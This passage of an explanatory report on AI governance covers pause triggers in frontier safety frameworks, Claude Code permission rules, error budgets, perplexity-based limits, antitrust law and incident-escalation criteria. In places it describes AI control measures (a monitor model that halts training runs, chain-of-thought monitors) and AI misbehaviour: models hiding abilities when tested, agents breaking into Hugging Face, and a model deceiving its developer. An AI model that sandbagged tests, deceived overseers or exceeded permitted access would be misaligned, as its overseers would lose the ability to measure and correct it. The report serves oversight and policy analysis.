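A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation before release. The developer also doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access afterwards, publish a summary of its report on the model or update that report every six months. The developer must still justify the classification to the AI Office.

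The second condition lets the developer disregard "minor increases" in ability that don't materially increase the risk, but the Code does not define how small an increase must be to count as minor. Suppose a developer accepts two points on a 100-point test as minor and releases five models, using each as the reference for the next. The fifth could score ten points above the original reference model even though no single step exceeded two.

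The Code seems to prevent this, though not explicitly. A reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment. The Code describes similarly safe models as having skipped or reduced parts of that assessment, which suggests they can't serve as references themselves. A developer could argue that such a model has completed every part that applied to it. The AI Office could settle this by requiring every comparison to go back to a fully assessed model.

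A reference model can also turn out to be less safe than its developer believed. The developer then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped, which is long compared with the interval between model releases. During those months outsiders may not know which models are affected, because the developer need not publish a summary for a similarly safe model. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the Code's limited disclosure for reducing public scrutiny.

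### Error budgets

The engineers who keep Google's services running limit the total amount of failure instead of listing the permitted changes. In this approach, called site reliability engineering, a team sets a target, such as having its service available 99.9% of the time over 28 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget:

28 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 40,320 minutes

0.1% × 40,320 minutes = about 40 minutes

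An example policy that Google published in *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) lets a team release changes when it likes, as long as the service has been down for less than 40 minutes in the past 28 days. A team that exceeds this 40-minute budget must halt all releases, except those for the most urgent problems and security fixes, until the service is back within its target. A single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget, or about eight minutes, requires a written review. If people disagree about how to apply the policy, the chief technology officer decides.

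An error budget deals well with small failures that add up. Twenty releases that each cause two minutes of downtime use up the budget just as one 40-minute outage does. The restart condition is also clear because the 28-day period moves forward each day, so old failures eventually stop counting and the team can calculate when.

However, the budget allows a service to become less reliable until it reaches the target. A service that is available 99.99% of the time is down for about four minutes in 28 days, and its downtime could grow tenfold without a freeze. A team that used the whole budget in every period would have nearly nine hours of downtime a year without breaking the rule.

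What the team counts as a failure also matters. The retailer's refund agent was fully available while it paid people who had received their whole order. The retailer could instead set a budget for wrong refunds. It pays about 24,000 refunds in four weeks, so a target of 98.5% correct would allow 360 wrong ones. The usual error rate of 1% would use 240 of these. The faulty update caused losses of $17,200, or about 430 refunds at the average of $40, and would have exhausted the budget within a day.

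The freeze would still have come late, because the retailer has to check a refund to learn that it was wrong, whereas monitoring software records an outage at once. The freeze would also have stopped only new releases, so the agent's payments would still need their own pause trigger.

### Allow, ask and deny

Coding agents need permissions for individual actions as well as for updates. Claude Code users can write allow rules for actions the agent may take without asking, ask rules for actions that need the user's approval, and deny rules for actions it may not take. The program checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules and then the allow rules, so a prohibition overrides a permission, as in AWS's system. A user might allow the agent to run tests, require it to ask before sending code to colleagues, and deny it access to a file of passwords. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar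 rules labelled "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden".

The default matters because many users never write rules of their own. Anthropic introduced the automatic checker in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). Before then, users who found the default requests tiresome had two ways to avoid them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They could run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they had to configure for each new capability, or switch off all requests, which Anthropic considered unsafe in most situations. By August the checker was the default on several plans, but Hyrax reports that enterprise customers still had to choose it.

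In March, users approved 93% of requests, according to Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code* (2026), which cites Anthropic. In August, they approved 97%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent's requests may have become safer. We can't tell which from these percentages alone.

Anthropic also reports that, among its business customers, users of the automatic checker submit about 25% more code changes. Keen users may be more likely to turn the checker on, so the checker may not have caused the whole difference. Any increase it did cause means more work for the people who review code afterwards.

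People can use the time saved to keep manually approving actions that affect others. Kai, an engineer Anthropic interviewed for *Running auto mode in production*, uses the automatic checker for all his own coding and often has three or four sessions running at once. When the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, he switches back to manual approval and reads each review. His rule depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake, which is easier to judge in advance than whether a command is dangerous.

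Allow rules that look harmless one at a time can permit much more in combination. Suppose a user allows an agent to edit files in a project and to run the project's tests. Tests are programs stored in files, so the agent can write any commands into a test and then run it. Together, the two rules permit almost anything the user's account can do, unless a sandbox or a separate check prevents it.

Permissions also accumulate. When Claude Code asks about a command, the user can approve it and choose not to see further requests of that kind. People make this choice while trying to finish something else, and few go back to remove old rules. Permitted edits accumulate too. An agent can rewrite a payment system through several hundred small changes, none of which would worry a reviewer. A limit on the total would help, such as a rule that a person must read the code once the agent has changed 1,000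 lines since the last review.

### Measuring the total change

Suppose each of the retailer's weekly updates adds one wrong refund per thousand. On the test set of 400 past cases, that is an average of 0.4 extra errors, too few to notice, so every update could pass its test. But the error rate would double from 1% to 2% after ten updates and exceed 6% after a year.

The pause trigger based on the retailer's weekly sample would probably catch this sooner, because it measures results instead of individual changes. It would have about a 50% chance of firing within the first five weeks of this decline and about a 90% chance within ten.

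Staff who then had to explain the cause before restarting would naturally look at the most recent update. If the trigger fired in the tenth week, that update would account for only a tenth of the increase, so going back to the previous version would barely help. The team would need to compare the current version with the one from ten weeks earlier, but few organisations will have kept an old version ready to run unless a rule requires it.

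Some developers use AI judges, models that grade the output of other models, to choose between possible updates, and these judges can change too. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that methods for separating changes in the judge from changes in the system are supported mainly by preprints. FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selects under an authorised plan. Each time the judge changes, a company could also test it on a fixed set of cases that people have graded.

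Statisticians have begun to work on guarantees for systems that keep changing. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers an AI analyst that decides one study after another while its decision procedure changes. It aims to control the rate of false positives over the analyst's lifetime, and it allows the analyst to defer a study to a human expert. The theory covers statistical decisions, but much of what an AI agent does has no equally clear definition of an error.

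A simpler rule would suit the retailer. Each month it could run the current version and the last version fully reviewed by people on the same 1,000 recent requests. If they disagreed on more than 30, the next update would need fresh approval. The comparison would detect a change in behaviour before anyone had decided which version was right.

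## Rules that say when work must stop

The retailer's pause triggers are based on wrong or unusual refunds that have already gone out. Developers of the most capable AI models have written triggers meant to take effect before any harm occurs, so these are based on what a model could do. Such triggers can stop a model's release or even its training. The companies have rewritten them several times since 2023, and much of the rewriting concerns what a company must do when its rivals don't pause.

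### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first frontier safety framework. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels by the danger they could pose and attached safeguards to each level. Anthropic promised to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever it became able to build larger models before it could meet the safeguards for their level. It would repeat its tests each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold.

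Anthropic could loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, added a broader exception. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Its reasoning was that its share of the added risk would be small.

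Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reversed the default. Anthropic now commits to delaying development or deployment over catastrophic risk only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for its safeguards, and regular Risk Reports that explain its assessment of how dangerous its models are.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop alone if competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that its tests were too ambiguous to show when a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest safeguards without industry-wide coordination. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, welcomed the added transparency but warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually, with no single moment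 that sets off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument against pausing is reasonable for a company with close rivals. But if close rivals all copied the rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to stop, even if they all thought the danger was serious. A company can still choose to delay, as Anthropic did in November, but its product teams can't count on that.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

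OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability and sets two capability thresholds for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat without a person |
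| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a person, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months |

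OpenAI must have security controls in place while developing a model that reaches High, and may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For self-improvement, however, the only specific requirement at High is security controls.

At Critical, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this rule ends the halt once OpenAI has written the standard. But the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so the model should then have to meet the standard before work resumes. OpenAI both writes the standard and judges whether the model meets it.

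One of the self-improvement tests would trigger a pause late. It looks for a new model generation built in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and OpenAI gives four weeks as an example. If the company waited three months to confirm that pace, it would build about three new generations first. OpenAI calls this the lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, an AI research scientist better than any human, but it gives no test score for recognising one.

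The framework also has an exception for rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

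These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's, under which the commitment lapses as soon as the company no longer believes it leads. OpenAI may also be unable to tell whether they are met, because outsiders can seldom inspect a competitor's safeguards. The last condition requires more protection than the least careful company provides, but sets no fixed minimum. If that company halves its protection, every company using the same clause can lower its own most of the way to the new level.

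In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European law, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). In August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its safety rules. It has released the new practices piecemeal. In September it described its requirements for continuing training and said it was working on a framework to codify its training practices. In November it described its reviews between stages.

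### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework lists critical capability levels and sets alert thresholds below them to give the company time to act. When a model reaches an alert threshold, a governance body such as the company's AGI Safety Council reviews and approves a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The requirement for a plan does not specify what work must stop in the meantime, although public release depends on an approved safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The company's first framework, published in May 2024, included an outright hold on deployment or development among the possible responses if safeguards were not ready.

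The EU's Code of Practice has the broadest rule. A developer that signs the code may develop, sell or use a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or expects that it soon won't, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The developer sets the levels of risk it will accept, but must justify them to the AI Office and leave a margin for error.

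| | Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Dangerous abilities in tests | Catastrophic risk, and lead over rivals | Three kinds of ability | Abilities in several areas of risk | Risk from the model, including its abilities |
| Threshold | Signs of the next safety level | Serious risk while the company leads | High or Critical | Alert threshold ahead of a critical level | Developer's own limit of acceptable risk |
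| Activity stopped | Scaling or deployment | Development or deployment | Deployment at High, development at Critical | Deployment | Development, sale or use |
| Who decides | The company | The company's leaders | Leadership, under a board committee's oversight | Internal governance bodies | The developer, supervised by the AI Office |
| Restart condition | Safeguards for the level are ready | Strong argument that the risk is contained | High: sufficient safeguards. Critical: a specified standard | Approved safety case | New finding that the risk is acceptable |
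| Exceptions | Extreme emergency | No duty without a significant lead | Rival without comparable safeguards, on four conditions | Adoption may depend on what other developers do | Signing is voluntary |

In every column, the developer takes the measurement and decides what it means. Only the EU Code gives a public authority a role. None of the restart conditions includes a number, so the companies will likely have the arguments they avoided when writing the rules later, when a product is waiting.

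### When a company cannot rule a danger out

Tests of dangerous abilities often have unclear results, so a trigger needs a rule for handling them. The rule could require a company to stop only once it has shown that a model has crossed the threshold. Under the stricter "cannot rule out" standard, the company must treat the threshold as crossed unless it can show otherwise. Anthropic took this approach in May 2025, when it applied its third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them.

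The difference can be large. Karnofsky's tripwire for weapons advice was a 10% chance that a novice would succeed. Suppose a company runs 50 trials of a harmless stand-in task, and counts a result as proven only if it would arise by chance at most 5% of the time. Ten or more successes would show that the true rate is above 10%, and one or none would show that it is below. With two to nine successes, the company could show neither, so the model could go ahead under the first standard but not under the second.

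If a model's true success rate is 15%, which is above the threshold, the first standard would stop it only about 21% of the time, whereas "cannot rule out" would stop it more than 99% of the time. However, "cannot rule out" also causes false alarms. A model with a true rate of 4%, safely below the threshold, would still fail about 60% of tests. With 500 trials instead of 50, it would almost always pass.

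The two standards therefore give companies opposite incentives. A company with weak tests rarely has to stop if someone else must prove the danger, but if the company must rule the danger out, it loses launches when its tests are weak and so has a reason to pay for better ones.

Better tests may not be enough if models behave differently when they detect a test. OpenAI's framework suggests that if a model may be hiding its ability, the company should assume a conservative upper bound on what it can do. For a very capable model, that bound could exceed the threshold whatever the model's test score. The company would then have to show that its safeguards work instead of arguing that the model is harmless.

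### How firm the commitments are

METR counted eight companies with conditions for halting development, but the count does not measure how binding those conditions are. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

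Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the AI company Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from lacking measures that at least one company has already written down.

Stelling and colleagues' benchmark includes a commitment to pause development or deployment if a company can't achieve the required level of control, and to stay paused until it can. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing pauses, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Without such a figure, a reader can't tell whether a company that carried on had broken its policy. Several companies measured their risk against competitors' risk, which Stelling and colleagues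 warn could let standards weaken across the industry.

The benchmark for these scores is SaferAI's own earlier proposal, and another organisation could weight the criteria differently. The scores measure whether a company has put a commitment in writing, which is a poor guide to how well it would carry the commitment out. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before version 3.0.

Vague wording may become more attractive to developers as the law begins to enforce their frameworks. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A court can recognise when a company breaks a promise to stop at a stated score, but a company that says only that it "may consider" stopping can hardly break its promise. A law that penalizes violations would therefore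 also need to set minimum requirements for what a framework promises.

### Safety cases before training continues

The proposals of autumn 2026 try to fill gaps in the older frameworks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. OpenAI wants this documentation to eventually meet the standard of a safety case, but calls that an aspiration for now.

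This is fresh approval for a small number of very large decisions, much as the cost comparison favoured for grave updates.

The guidelines also contain pause triggers in the ordinary sense. 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three ways for a run to stop:

- If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.
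- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security hole, a prepared plan pauses every affected run.
- Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can veto a run alone.

The rule on unanswered alerts is well designed because the run stops if nobody responds, whereas in most organisations work continues when a warning is ignored. The individual vetoes also make it easier to stop than to proceed. But the reviewers all work for OpenAI and face the same launch dates, and the guidelines cover only this stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they do not apply to internal or external deployment.

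OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to deployment. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. During research it has no live internet access, because OpenAI doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm. As the model gains access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls built into the products. OpenAI gives no pass mark for the reviews. It says its Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the conclusions, the kind of wording Stelling and colleagues criticised.

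OpenAI has also built a system for stopping runs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service that must authorize each model before it produces an answer. An agent needs an approved safety case to run. A second model monitors the one in training and can trigger a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. If the service fails, every request stays blocked until someone restores it.

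The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to intervene, so they cover only the stopping time in the exposure formula. If 1,000 agents each take one action every five seconds, they could take 7,000 actions after the order to stop, in addition to any they took before the monitor detected a problem. The company attributes the delay to stored permissions and aims to reduce it to zero, but detection time will usually matter more.

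### Amodei's principles and the waiting period

OpenAI's guidelines bind only OpenAI. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for a law that would bind every leading developer. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the five:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
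2. Independent testers examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. A powerful new model waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it helps develop a more advanced successor.
5. Companies meet compulsory safety thresholds before advancing further.

The waiting period is an unusual pause trigger because it applies to every sufficiently powerful new model, so nobody has to measure danger precisely or prove that something is wrong. It stops only one use of the model. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models.

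The effect of a wait depends on how fast development is. Suppose a company takes 182 days to build each generation of model and starts on the next only after the wait. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8%, and a 90-day wait lengthens it by 49%. If AI shortens the cycle to 28 days, as in OpenAI's example for Critical self-improvement, the 14-day wait lengthens it by half and the 90-day wait makes the cycle more than four times as long. The rule would have little effect today and the most effect when a slowdown would be most valuable. In practice, people and older models could keep working during the wait, so the effect would be smaller.

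A wait also needs a restart condition other than the date. Without one, the company may use the model on day 60 even if testers find a serious problem on day 59. Amodei's second and fifth principles would supply that condition, provided the law connects them to the wait.

Amodei still thinks a full halt is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then take the lead. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have proposed banning AI too powerful for humans to control. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is competing in the race it wants to slow, and finds even its best practice badly inadequate. He notes that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum and opposes broad federal preemption, which would stop states from setting stricter rules.

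The companies also disagree about state power. In September, OpenAI proposed international technical standards that would not automatically create licences or compulsory reviews before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*. Amodei's second principle, by contrast, would let a government refuse a model outright.

### Limits measured by perplexity

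A shared limit needs a quantity that every company can measure. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed one that researchers already use during pretraining, when a model learns by predicting what comes next in a vast body of data.

A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

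log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Better predictions lower both figures. The probabilities below are geometric means of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens, assuming natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
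| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before anyone crosses it. His example of such a requirement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. He expects AI to speed up research on pretraining, perhaps as soon as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring will keep pace.

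A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, built this into a broader policy. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on how well they can monitor the model. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman asked other leading developers to make the same commitment.

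Pachocki's proposal would use perplexity, alongside other tests, to determine when further development must stop. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

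The measurement has several weaknesses. Log-perplexity is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently, so models that predict a passage equally well can get different scores. For example, if two models both have a total score of 99 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.99 and 1.24. Averaging over characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a common passage that none of their models had seen in training. OpenAI measured its own models on its internal code, which rivals don't have. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

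More seriously, perplexity doesn't reflect anything a company does after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4 might not have triggered a pause in that time, even though the models improved enormously. A binding limit would also push companies to seek gains in later stages of training, where it doesn't apply.

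Perplexity also differs from older thresholds because no particular value corresponds to a particular danger, whereas Karnofsky's tripwire is tied to a specific harm. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and Pachocki does not know which will appear in the next range. He treats this as an argument for the metric, since companies may not be testing for the abilities that matter. That is a fair reason to use perplexity to decide when to examine a model more closely, but it helps much less in deciding when a model is safe enough to continue, so the proposal needs a separate test of monitoring.

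Perplexity also has a lower bound, because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

Even so, if a company finds a more efficient way to train and builds a stronger model with the same computers, the model's perplexity would reveal the improvement, while a cap on computing power would miss it. Perplexity would work best as one of several triggers, any of which could stop the work.

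### Why competition law matters

Under a shared limit, rivals agree on how quickly they will improve their products, which competition law often forbids. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty is more explicit and lists agreements that limit "technical development" among those it prohibits.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that defended a pause by arguing that racing is dangerous would have to explain why their case is different.

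European decisions on agreements that limit what firms make show how much depends on the content of the agreement. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had held back a cleaner product by agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In 1999 it had allowed makers of washing machines to agree to stop producing their least efficient models, finding that buyers and the environment would gain.

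A pacing agreement resembles both, because it withholds a better product from customers for a time and may spare them and everyone else a serious danger. An EU exemption would require the companies to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is no wider than necessary and that competition survives. A limit that applies until a stated safety test is passed should be easier to defend than a fixed delay, which could continue after the reason for it has gone.

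Setting standards is usually legally safer than agreeing directly on output, but members of a standards body can misuse it. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld liability for a maker of steel conduit that had helped pack a standards meeting to keep out plastic conduit. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. If these three companies write tests that only they can afford to pass, smaller developers will have a similar complaint.

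Mutual conditional pledges, the arrangement that theory favours, therefore carry the most antitrust risk, because they are plainly agreements between competitors. A company that pauses alone makes no agreement. Legislation like Amodei's avoids the problem because the state imposes the pause, and American law generally protects rivals who lobby for a statute together. The Defense Production Act offers a narrower route, under which the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies and give them a defence against antitrust claims for actions that carry it out.

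## Scales that grade incidents and capabilities

OpenAI's High and Critical levels grade what a model could do. Companies also have to grade what their systems have done and nearly done. People who followed a single scale for all three would often respond wrongly, even though it would be easier to remember.

### Why one scale is not enough

In January 2026, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens, keys that let software act through an account. Because they gave warning, the exposure was contained within hours. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) rated the harm that occurred at two or three out of five, and the harm a malicious intruder could have done at four or five.

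A company that recorded only the first rating would have little reason to hurry, even though other platforms might have the same flaw. If it recorded only the second, it would call out a crisis team for a flaw that had already been fixed, and its records would not distinguish this event from one in which thieves had emptied people's accounts. A capability grade would not help, because the flaw was in a database, not in a model's capabilities.

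| | What a model could do | What nearly happened | What did happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests, before any event | One event, and a judgement about how else it might have ended | Losses and injuries, which may take months to count |
| Thing graded | The model | The fault, in every system that shares it | The event, or a group of events with one cause |
| Response | Lasting safeguards | Warnings to others, and a search for the same fault | Containment, repair and compensation |
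| Deadline | Before release or further training | Before the fault causes harm elsewhere | Hours or days from discovery |

Multiplying harm by likelihood doesn't turn incident and capability scales into one scale. A 10% chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $1 million, but prevention is useful only in the first case and compensation is needed only in the second.

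### Legal classes and their deadlines

The main AI laws mostly grade what did happen. This table shows which events a company must report and how long it has.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Incident and deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the AI Office | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days. Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights: 5 days. Death: 10 days. Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment: 15 days | The developer learns that its model was involved |
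| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to a national market surveillance authority | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement: 2 days. Death: 10 days. Other serious incidents: 15 days | The provider, or in some cases the business using the system, becomes aware of the incident |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model's dangerous deception of its developer: 15 days. Imminent risk of death or serious injury: 24 hours, to a public safety authority | The developer discovers the incident |
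| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models, to the Department of Financial Services | Much the same incidents as in California: 72 hours. Imminent risk of death or serious injury: 24 hours, to a public safety authority | The developer learns of the incident |

In all four, the start of the reporting period depends on what the company knows, so in practice the company decides when it has started. An authority can argue afterwards that the company knew sooner. Suppose a developer hears of a death on 2 March and traces it to its model on 20 March. Under the Code, the ten days run from 20 March, so a developer that investigates slowly can also report later. If Article 73 applied, a regulator could argue that the period began on 2 March, because the article refers to awareness of the incident.

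Some classes are easier to apply than others. The AI Act's "serious incident" includes a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company would first have to list those obligations, decide what breaches each one and work out how a breach would show up in its data. California's definition of catastrophic risk sets numeric thresholds, but they are very high: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall below both thresholds.

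The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms, sets more practical limits. They include more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption and more than €100,000 in costs. A duty manager could check most of these within a day or two.

The laws also differ on incidents whose harm the developer can't see. Theft of a model's weights counts as an incident in itself under the Code, but in California it counts only if it leads to death or injury, which would probably happen far from the developer and perhaps months later.

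### The escalation framework of Gomez and colleagues

Gomez and colleagues, a team from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and the research organisation The Future Society, set out in April 2026 to identify incidents that need an international response. Their framework has three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries must coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

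1. Did an AI system help cause the incident? The assessor records a confidence level, and a case with unclear evidence stays open provisionally. If AI played no part, discard.
2. Does the incident fall in a field that the applicable law excludes, such as military use? If so, discard.
3. Has a model given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, without confirmed containment? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can correct the system or shut it down? If any answer is yes, escalate immediately.
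4. Does the incident share a cause with a recent one? "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for a similar use or group of users, and 90 for the same behaviour in different models. If so, add the harms together and assess the group.
5. Has harm in any one of ten categories, such as physical injury, financial loss or privacy, reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)? If so, escalate.
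6. Has harm occurred in two or more countries? If so, escalate. If it has not, but harm is still spreading along a path that crosses borders, escalate when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible. Otherwise, alert.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences in others? If so, escalate.
8. Was there a near miss that would have reached level 4 or 5, through a fault that other developers' or countries' systems could share? If so, alert. Discard everything else.

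The third criterion, the immediate-escalation gate, applies even if nobody has been harmed yet. It follows the World Health Organization's list of diseases, including smallpox, that countries must report from the first case. Gomez and colleagues consider it justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the dangerous event and its results.

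For the seventh criterion, the assessor asks whether anyone can stop the harmful process, regain control of the system, restore the model and its data, and repair the wider effects on society. Each step depends on the one before. For example, a company can block a source of false training data in hours, but may have to retrain the model to remove what it learned from that data.

If a fault nearly caused a catastrophe but could affect only one developer's system, the result at the near-miss gate is "discard", though that developer or its government may still investigate.

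The published versions differ on when to escalate an incident. The detailed version calls for escalation if an incident reaches level 4 or has caused harm in two countries. The short workshop paper requires both severe harm and spread across borders, unless the third criterion applies.

### How the framework was built and tested

Gomez and colleagues began with 27 possible criteria from AI law, incident databases and rules in fields such as health, finance and cybersecurity. They kept those that affected the decision, had a precedent and could work with the information available early on. They dropped intent, for example, because investigators rarely know it at first and an outbreak needs reporting whether or not it was deliberate.

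The team then applied the criteria to ten incidents and varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

- Five escalated: a state-sponsored spying campaign that used Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with xAI's chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations.
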